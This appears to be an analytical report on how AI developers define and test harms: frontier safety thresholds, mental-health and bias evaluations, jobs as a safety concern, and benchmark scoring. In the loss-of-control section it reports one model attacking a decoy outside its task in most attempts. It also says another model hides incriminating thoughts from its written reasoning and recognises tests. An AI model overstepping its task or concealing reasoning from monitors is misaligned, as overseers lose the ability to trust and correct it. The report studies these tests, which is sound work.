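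The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also covered models that might undermine human control. None of the three companies' policies makes a model's release depend on test results for bias, privacy, mental health or jobs.

### What happens at a threshold

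Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after deciding that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before putting the model on sale, OpenAI encrypted the stored copies, isolated the model more strictly, trained it to resist jailbreaks and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

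GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking, High for biological and chemical weapons, and High for AI self-improvement. No earlier OpenAI release had been rated High for self-improvement.

Reaching one of these thresholds therefore triggers safeguards, and the company decides whether those safeguards are good enough. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the internal safety group's recommendations or decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions.

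The researchers also call the framework "nothing more than a PDF file". That was fair in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, but the law helps much less when the framework itself permits the decision. The paper's complaint that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm is weaker. OpenAI was closer to indifferent, having stopped using the "Medium" label because it made no difference to the company's safety work.

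It can also be hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise that helped the company decide whether Mythos 5.2 had reached CB-2. Participants used the model on difficult research tasks in two scenarios, one about rare earths and one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

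Anthropic concluded that the model was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. The threshold is described in words, so Anthropic had to judge afterwards whether the exercise's several numerical results met it. Khlaaf's demand for a pass mark applies to these tests as much as to tests for bias.

The same problem led to an open disagreement about automated research. METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't triggered the relevant threshold, and Mowshowitz thinks that was wrong. If the threshold had been a number, such as a twofold speedup, they could at least have argued about the measurement instead of what the rule meant.

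### Persuasion leaves one policy and enters another

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. It barred the release of any model still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion and released it. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with the risk in other ways, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

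The British institute measured persuasion in experiments with tens of thousands of people, so OpenAI's requirement that risks be measurable probably wasn't the obstacle. Persuasion is a less clear example of a harm that kills thousands of people or happens too suddenly to correct. A false belief can spread widely and do great damage, but usually over weeks or months, through many people's decisions.

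Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company said the threshold came from its own research on how AI manipulates people. The law may have contributed too, because Google had signed the EU code, which in July had made manipulation a risk that signatories must assess. But OpenAI also signed the code and had the same body of research available, and it hasn't put persuasion back among its tracked risks.

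### Mental health becomes a routine test

In October 2025, OpenAI began testing for two harms unrelated to weapons. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results of an update meant to help ChatGPT recognise people in distress. One new test checked for answers that feed an unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. The other used situations in which a user might be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania.

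A language model graded the answers against OpenAI's policies. The company built the tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reported that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it had promised better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. Lawsuits probably added to the pressure. Later that month, the parents of a US teenager sued the company for wrongful death. dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility but committed to improving its models' responses to signs of a crisis. That lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had promised the benchmarks before it was filed.

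The tests have since become more demanding. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first evaluations designed for users under 18. The GPT-6 Astra card reports on six areas of these evaluations: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and activities. It also describes tests in which a program plays a user in difficulty and responds to what the model says. OpenAI counts how many of the model's messages comply with OpenAI's policies, because a chatbot that starts well may give worse answers later in a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, added results for a test called MentalHealthBench.

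OpenAI found that Astra did better than its predecessor in all six areas for under-18s. A month later, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). These findings could both be right, because OpenAI was comparing a new model with an older one by its own standards, and a model can improve a great deal without becoming suitable for a thirteen-year-old. When a routine test has no pass mark, someone else has to judge whether the model is suitable.

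OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance while the American and British governments were narrowing what they meant by safety. Neither government had told it to. The company had reasons to start testing that an official list of harms alone wouldn't have supplied: people used its product when they were distressed, some individual cases had been terrible, and its legal risk was growing.

### What the 2026 system cards cover

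The table compares what the two companies' cards from September to November 2026 report on seven harms.

| Harm | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic: Claude 5.1 and 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold; 6.2 rated High | Threshold; 5.2 judged below CB-2 |
| Hacking | Threshold; both rated Critical | Many tests; no named level in the 5.1 card's summary |
| Automated AI research | Threshold; 6.2 rated High | Threshold; 5.2 judged not to have reached it; METR tested the model |
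| Loss of control | Many numerical scores; outside tests by Britain's institute | Catastrophic risk rated "low"; outside tests by Britain's institute |
| Mental health | Numerical scores; no threshold | Routine tests of user wellbeing; no threshold |
| Bias | No section of its own among Astra's main safety tests | Routine tests; no threshold |
| Jobs | No section among Astra's main safety tests | Not among the tests in the 5.1 card's summary |

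Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that a risk can affect a release even when a company's summary includes no level for it. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards on biology and hacking, and lets organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos, but no one has to apply for access because of a model's bias score.

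OpenAI seems to report less on bias than it used to. Its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 had a section on bias. The Astra card, published nine months later, had sections on jailbreaks, health, false statements, alignment and monitoring, but none on bias. OpenAI may still test for bias without reporting it, or count some of it under hateful content, which the card covers for images. Anthropic says in its summary that it evaluates "bias and integrity" as part of a standard set of safety tests, on which Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5.

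Loss of control has received much more attention, largely because of the Hugging Face hack. After that incident, OpenAI built a new test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym. In these hacking exercises, a model has to retrieve hidden text. Testers placed a second, decoy text inside the equipment that ran the exercise, where a model could reach it only by attacking something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3% of attempts.

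OpenAI cautions that a zero on this test doesn't prove that the model will respect every limit elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than Sol at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, which is another reason for caution. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them. These problems can make a good score hard to interpret, even when a developer has spent heavily on a severe risk.

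The loss-of-control tests also receive more outside scrutiny than most. OpenAI's Astra card includes sections on alignment tests by the British institute and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and another on the institute's work on monitoring. OpenAI also runs alignment tests that can block the internal use of a new model, but its account of them does not state a pass mark. Companies measure AI's economic effects, including those on jobs, in separate research that does not affect whether they release a model.

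### Reporting on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, is the most thorough study of what developers publish about everyday harms. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

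On each subject, a report got 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a full account of the evaluation. For environmental impact and financial cost, the researchers looked instead for details of hardware and resources. Two people scored 390 of the items independently as a check.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks, because the comparison is partly between everything developers published and the work of outsiders who had chosen to study the subject. The researchers found outside papers by searching for work on each subject, so a paper that ignored bias would not have been included in the bias group, while a developer that ignored bias got a zero.

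The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published after release. Based on the study's quarterly figures, the 186 release reports alone average about 0.56, the same as the average for companies. Academic developers averaged 0.77 and governments 0.36. Developers covered working conditions least, mentioning them in only about 8% of reports.

A company can evidently have a policy on catastrophic risks and still report on social impacts in more detail than its rivals. Google, which has a long list of severe-risk thresholds, had the highest average score for social impact reporting in a sample of 16 developers, at 1.30. OpenAI scored 0.74, Anthropic 0.51, and Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety policy, 0.32. The sample is small, and Google's size may explain its position.

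### Why developers reported less

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental cost had declined. Meta, for example, gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its latest release. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. These are the average scores for release reports in five selected quarters:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
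|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and nonprofit developers. They gave several different reasons:

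- **Politics:** One person at a company said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies would rather publish nothing than look bad.
- **Measurement:** An interviewee said that bias depended too much on context and that no evaluations existed for it. Another found sensitive content easier to define and measure than the other subjects.
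- **Reputation:** Companies fear embarrassment from offensive output, so toxicity is already part of how they manage corporate risk. Unequal performance attracts less attention.
- **Money and law:** One interviewee said that companies often run these evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

The researchers found many outside studies of bias, so the claim that no evaluations exist for it is too strong. The interviewee may have meant that no single score for bias would satisfy everyone, which is true but also applies to weapons.

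Measurability doesn't fully explain what developers report, and the best evidence is environmental impact. Developers used to publish details of their hardware and emissions, but most have stopped. Emissions are partly difficult to calculate because they depend on where a data centre gets its power, and some providers won't disclose the location, but this was also true in 2022. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers can report this information when they want to, and that their incentives changed.

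The average bias score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, its highest level since early 2023, so the decline in scores was not steady. Only 11 models came out that quarter, and four reports with full detail on bias and seven with none would be enough to produce that average. The rise may only reflect which developers happened to release models that summer. The previous year's low scores could partly have the same explanation, though the declines within individual companies are harder to explain that way.

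The study can't show whether tests for weapons and hacking have displaced tests for bias. The researchers have no score for severe risks to compare with the score for bias, because they left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the British institute, whose work on subjects such as biosecurity fell outside the seven categories. One interviewee mentioned a shortage of research staff, but none of those quoted said that weapons testing had caused it.

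The scores also measure what developers published, which may differ from what they tested. A company that "downplays" bias might run the same tests as before and keep the results private. That would be bad for customers and researchers, who couldn't check the work, but it wouldn't mean that the company had moved staff from working on one harm to another. Finding that out would require the company's records of staff hours spent on each harm before and after it adopted its frontier safety policy, and system cards don't usually include those records.

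## Jobs and workers in safety documents and tests

OpenAI measures how well AI models do professional work, and Anthropic measures which kinds of work people give to Claude. Neither company treats these measurements as safety tests. Governments have written about jobs in their AI safety documents since at least 2023, mostly to ask for reports or promise training. Jobs are therefore a good case for studying whether naming a harm leads anyone to test for it.

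### What the documents asked for

Biden's 2023 executive order had a section on supporting workers, which HackerNoon reprinted as *Biden signs executive order to support workers affected by AI*. It required two reports within 180 days, one from the Council of Economic Advisers on AI's effects on the labour market and one from the labour secretary on how well federal agencies could support people who lost their jobs to AI. According to NELP's *Worker Policy Watch*, the order also told the Labor Department to write best practices for employers that use AI and guidance on nondiscrimination in hiring. None of these provisions called for developers to test models.

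The most thorough official treatment of jobs is in the International AI Safety Report, an international expert review of the evidence that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) already had a section on labour market risks. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), cited evidence that losing a job involuntarily raises a worker's risk of death by 50–100% within a year, with a smaller increase for the next 20 years. This is a reason to count job loss as a safety problem in a fairly literal sense.

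If 3 in 1,000 workers would normally die in a year, one million layoffs would mean 1,500 to 3,000 extra deaths in the first year. That many deaths could conceivably meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but severity is only one of its criteria for tracking a risk. The mortality estimates come from earlier layoffs and may not hold for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These jobs are "exposed", which means only that AI can do or help with some of their tasks. Most research on AI's effect on employment relies on exposure because few countries collect data on how much each occupation uses AI.

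Summit declarations contain less about jobs. The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit listed AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets" as one of its priorities. The French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025) referred to forthcoming recommendations on work from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A year later, 90 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The declaration notes voluntary principles for reskilling and a "playbook" on workforce development, but it never mentions job losses. It covers work under "human capital", not in the paragraphs on secure and trusted AI. Like the 2023 White House pledge, it discusses workers mainly as people to train.

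### Professional work as a benchmark

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which tests professional work. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output. OpenAI chose occupations in which people work mostly on computers and which account for a large share of total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design, and takes an expert seven hours on average.

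Experts from the relevant occupations graded a smaller set of 220 tasks. Each grader read the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a model. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders may sometimes have guessed the source of the work, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

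In 2025, the best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of cases. Models have improved a lot since then. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, partly because they considered style and layout as well as accuracy.

GDPval's tasks are also more clearly specified than work usually is. Each request contains all the information needed, so a model doesn't have to find out what a client wants or get an answer from a colleague. When the researchers gave a model less context, it did worse.

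Anthropic's Economic Index is based instead on what people already do with Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations by task and matches each task to the occupations that involve it. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* includes a chart comparing each occupation's share of these conversations with its share of American workers. Usage was highest for professions such as software development and lowest for physical work.

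The index classifies tasks, not the people doing them, so a teacher who asks Claude to fix a computer program adds to the figure for programming. Heavy use of Claude for an occupation's tasks could mean that its workers are getting more done, or that employers need fewer of them.

### Why these aren't safety tests

Neither measure has a threshold at which a company would delay a model, restrict it or even warn anyone. OpenAI's policy eventually requires new safeguards if a model gets much better at helping people make biological weapons, whereas getting much better at accountancy makes the model a better product. Patwardhan and colleagues accordingly estimate how much time and money businesses could save by using the models.

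A simple pass mark for GDPval would make little sense, because the model least likely to replace workers is one that fails every task, and nobody would buy that model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that the risks to workers and the gains in productivity often come from the same applications.

This can't be the whole explanation, because companies set thresholds for hacking ability, which is also useful. Defenders need it to find flaws before attackers do. A company can offer its best hacking model only to organisations it trusts, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but it can't usefully screen out customers who intend to employ fewer people, since that is legal and often why they want the product.

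### One model, several outcomes

Suppose ten accountants each produce 100 reports a year, and a new model lets each of them produce 125. That 25% gain is within the usual range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for experiments in real workplaces. What happens to their jobs depends on how many reports customers want:

| Reports that customers buy | Accountants needed |
|---|---|
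| 1,000, as before | 8 |
| 1,250, because prices fell | 10 |
| 1,500, because prices fell further | 12 |

The model and its benchmark score are the same in all three cases. The outcomes differ because customers respond differently to lower prices. A law that made dismissals expensive, or a firm that moved two accountants to other work, would also change the outcome. A tester who has only the model can't observe any of these things.

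The effects on employment and wages also depend on which tasks AI takes over. If it takes over the more expert parts of a job, more people can do what remains, which tends to raise employment and lower wages. If it takes over the parts that novices do, the remaining work needs more skill, so wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall. GDPval could show that a model is good at one expert task and one novice task, but not which effect will be larger in a particular occupation.

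### The case for an early warning

Patwardhan and colleagues have a good reason for testing models. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth lag behind what a technology can do. Before most employers have bought a model, a capability test can show what it might do.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that benchmarks such as GDPval may not reliably predict what will happen to employment or wages, but give some indication of which occupations AI is likely to affect. That seems about right. A labour ministry could use GDPval to decide which occupations to watch, but it would be unwise to use it to estimate how many people will need unemployment benefits.

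OpenAI could make the early-warning argument much easier to check by publishing which occupations it expects to shrink, and by when. Researchers could then compare those predictions with payroll records. Anthropic came somewhat closer in September 2026, when it described how the US job market might change under three levels of AI disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported the scenarios under a headline that gave a four-year timeframe for that loss. Outsiders can compare scenarios like these with later events, but the scenarios don't commit the company to do anything.

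### Asking employers

Some American legislators want to ask employers why they cut jobs, because employers know more about this than a benchmark can show. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills mostly aimed to collect better data or support training.

The most direct of these is the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. Every quarter, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to report four numbers:

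- people they laid off substantially because AI had taken over their work;
- people they hired substantially because of AI;
- jobs that someone held in the previous quarter and that the employer has decided not to fill because of AI;
- people they are retraining because of AI.

Under the bill, the Labor Department would publish summaries and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, and would decide which large private companies also had to report. Warner argued that "Good policy starts with good data" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

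The Senate referred the bill to committee in November 2025. If it isn't law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. An employer might blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales, since that sounds better to investors, or blame poor sales for cuts caused by AI to avoid bad publicity. The bill doesn't define "substantially due" or penalize false reports, so two companies could describe the same decision differently.

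Surveys already ask employers similar questions. S&P Global found that the share of firms reporting fewer staff because of AI was five percentage points higher than the share reporting more. Its previous survey had found no difference or slightly more firms reporting increases. This is useful evidence of a change in direction, but the calculation counts firms, not workers, so a company that cut three people has the same weight as one that cut 3,000.

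The bill would at least count people. Its larger weakness is that it would miss jobs that were never created. A company that bought an AI system instead of creating 50 entry-level posts could report zero, because it would have laid no one off and no worker would have left one of those posts vacant.

### What labour statistics can attribute to AI

The most important missing jobs may be those that people were never hired for. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a joint report on office careers. Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when the US AI Safety Institute opened, co-founded RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise the findings in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by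 about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing jobs.

The 1.5 million figure measures the gap from a trend line and doesn't show what caused it. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. In their subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's website, they are more confident that AI is a cause: "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

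Job advertisements are better evidence for that subtitle. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed. Interest rates affect both groups, so they can't easily explain the whole difference. The hiring boom might still explain it if the industries that now use the most AI also hired unusually many beginners in 2021.

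Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, addressed this problem more directly. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and controlled for firm-wide shocks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI still fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment stayed stable. The result held when they excluded technology firms, which makes the hiring boom a weaker explanation.

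Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI affected employment more than pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used Anthropic's Economic Index to identify the occupations where people use AI most. Real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The two findings may be compatible, since a fall in employment among the youngest workers can be hidden in the average for a whole occupation. But a government that relied on only one of these studies might prepare for job losses when the problem is wages, or the reverse.

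Results from other countries are milder. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found no broad upheaval. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to automation by AI and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between AI and overall employment.

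These studies make it fairly likely that AI is already reducing opportunities for some young office workers, but they give little support to claims of mass unemployment so far. None of them can attribute a lost job to a particular model, so a regulator couldn't use them to penalise a developer. A government could instead set a labour-market threshold, for example by expanding job programmes once entry-level hiring in exposed occupations fell by a set amount. It wouldn't have to prove that AI caused the fall, because graduates who can't find work need help whatever the cause.

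## Benchmarks that add many harms into one safety score

AI companies don't treat job losses as something to test for before release, but at least one safety benchmark has a category for displacing workers. It is one of several benchmarks whose makers try to cover a wide range of harms. To turn a broad definition of safety into a number, the makers list the harms, write prompts for each one, have a judge (usually another AI model) mark the answers, and average the marks.

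### From a list to a score

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its 314 kinds of risk from eight government frameworks from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Language models drafted prompts for each risk, and people edited them. GPT-4o then graded each tested model's answers, giving 1 for a refusal, 0 for detailed help and 0.5 for anything ambiguous. A model's score is the share of its answers that got a 1.

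The category on workers came from government documents such as Biden's executive order, and none of the company policies included it. Its prompts test whether a model refuses a risky request, so they can't show how many people the model will put out of work. A benchmark can therefore include a harm and score models on it without measuring what worried the people who listed it.

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, chose a shorter list. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 hazards that a working group agreed on, including violent crime, weapons, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical advice. MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the exact mix of judges secret so that developers can't tune their models to the test.

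| | AIR-Bench 2024 | AILuminate Safety v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 314 | 12 |
| Prompts | 5,694, or about 18 per harm | 12,000 in the official test, 1,000 per harm |
| Judge | GPT-4o, with instructions for each harm | Several language models together |
| Score | Share of requests refused | Share of unsafe answers, converted to one of five grades |
| Discrimination | Included | Hate speech only |
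| Minimum for each harm | None | None, but a separate grade for each |

The two benchmarks can give the same answer different scores. Detailed medical advice with a warning to see a doctor fails under AIR-Bench's general scoring rule, which ignores disclaimers. The same answer is acceptable in AILuminate, whose judges look for a disclaimer and don't check whether the advice is correct.

AILuminate leaves out bias because, according to MLCommons, detecting it takes a longer conversation or repeated interactions. The first version omitted bias because it didn't fit the test's format, not because anyone had decided that it wasn't a safety problem. A test that marks one answer at a time, like China's discrimination questions, can catch an insult but not unequal treatment. A group working with MLCommons has been developing pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, which would let a tester compare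 the answers.

AILuminate has since expanded, first by adding French, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* now lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese, 109 models tested, and a standard for AI agents in preparation. MLCommons has also released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse on adversarial prompts.

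### What an average can hide

Suppose a test has 970 prompts about ordinary harms and 30 about weapons. Model A handles almost all the ordinary prompts safely but fails half of the weapons prompts. Model B does slightly worse on the ordinary prompts but fails none of the weapons prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts handled safely | 99% of 970 | 97% of 970 |
| Weapons prompts handled safely | 50% of 30 | 100% of 30 |
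| Overall score | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Result with a 95% minimum for each group | Fail | Pass |

Model A has the higher average, even though it gave dangerous help on 15 weapons prompts. A separate minimum for each harm would prevent this, as it would with China's pooled 90% pass mark. A tester could set the minimum for weapons well above 95%.

However, 30 prompts are too few to support a strict minimum. If a model passed all 30, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1%, a tester would need about 300 prompts with no failures. With AIR-Bench's 18 or so prompts per harm, a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of about 15%. Long lists do cause dilution in this sense, because if the total number of prompts is fixed, adding harms makes the result for each one less certain. But it is easier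 to add prompts than to get more of experts' time, and AILuminate's 1,000 per hazard are enough for a fairly strict limit.

AILuminate's separate grades help, but its overall grade can still mislead. An "Excellent" model gives unsafe answers at most 0.1% of the time. The other grades are relative to a reference rate taken from the two safest small open models. A "Good" model gives unsafe answers at between half and one and a half times that rate, and a "Poor" model at least three times that rate.

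If the reference rate is 2% for every hazard, a model that gives 180 unsafe answers out of 12,000, all about weapons, has an overall rate of 1.5% and an overall grade of "Good". Its rate on weapons alone is 18%, nine times the reference, which is graded "Poor". Experts would look at the weapons grade. But Ghosh and colleagues designed the overall grade for nontechnical people deciding whether to release or buy a system, who are the least likely to check the grades for individual hazards. MLCommons could fix this by capping the overall grade at the weapons grade.

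Stricter thresholds for the worst hazards would also make sense. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes the trial version, said absolute limits would probably need to differ between hazards. Version 1.0 nevertheless uses the same scale for defamation and weapons.

AIR-Bench shows how a high average can hide low scores in some categories. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of all requests, the highest rate among the 22 models that Zeng and colleagues tested. It refused more than 90% of requests to make automated decisions about insurance, but fewer than 20% of those about housing and employment. It is debatable whether it should have refused more of these, since a recruiter may have good reasons to ask for help reviewing CVs. A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether the model's decisions about applicants were fair, which New York City's bias audits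 are meant to measure.

### Rare harms and severe ones

Most safety benchmarks count each failure equally. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those had a principled basis for their levels.

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting scores by how often people make each kind of request. They multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations in which the subject comes up. The table shows their formula applied to Claude 3 Haiku's results on AIR-Bench.

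| Subject | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | About 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | About 9,000 |

The paper gives different results for the last two subjects, which don't match its formula. Correcting them doesn't change the conclusion that refusal rates that look fairly similar can lead to very different numbers of unsafe answers in use.

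Weighting harms by frequency alone would shrink the weapons result almost to nothing, because very few people ask a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. Yu and colleagues therefore also want testers to account for severity. Testers would then have to decide how many pornographic stories are as bad as one working recipe for a nerve agent, which testing can't settle. Testers who use a simple average also make this judgment, because they treat the two as equal. Separate minimums at least let people set a limit for each harm without agreeing on how to weigh one against another.

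### Do bias questions crowd out loss of control?

Prandi and colleagues provide the most striking numbers in support of concerns about dilution. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU code says could lead to its four main risks. A question could count in more than one category.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 104,640 |
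| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| CBRN weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research | 0 |

Another table in the paper gives different totals, such as 55,831 for bias, but the differences are too small to matter. The researchers also calculated the shares within each benchmark and averaged them across benchmarks, so that the largest benchmark wouldn't dominate. On average, hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the relevant questions, reliability for 31.2% and bias for 17.2%.

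The study can't show that bias and hallucination have crowded out the worst risks, because the researchers chose the six benchmarks and none was a dedicated test of weapons, hacking or loss of control. Their survey of developers' reports listed SecureBio, a test that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used, but they left it out of the six. They included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, even though it didn't appear in any of the reports.

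The largest of the six, MMLU, is a general-knowledge exam. It supplied about 85% of the hallucination questions, because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. Those questions were not written in place of tests of whether a model could escape human control. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplied an even larger share of the bias questions, 96.4%. Without BBQ, there would have been about 2,000 questions on bias and still none on evading oversight.

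The number of prompts is also a poor measure of effort. The trial version of AILuminate had 27,250 prompts about hate and 2,290 about weapons, although its makers started from 100 sentence fragments about hate and 110 about weapons. The hate set grew larger because the makers inserted the names of many groups into the same templates.

Tests for severe risks often have few questions but take a lot of work. Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2 had 32 participants and two scenarios, so this method would count it as two questions at most. Prandi and colleagues looked only at public question sets, which left out the private tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control that companies and government institutes run.

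The study's claims about coverage also depend heavily on how the researchers grouped the categories. They report that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, because they count hallucination and bias as parts of it. Only 0.3% test manipulation or deception directly. A developer that used the larger figure as evidence of compliance would badly mislead the regulator.

Prandi and colleagues make a stronger case for their more modest conclusion, that public benchmarks alone aren't enough to show that a company has assessed the risks in the code. Someone has to build tests for evading oversight, but deleting bias questions wouldn't help them do it.

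### Eight benchmarks, three patterns

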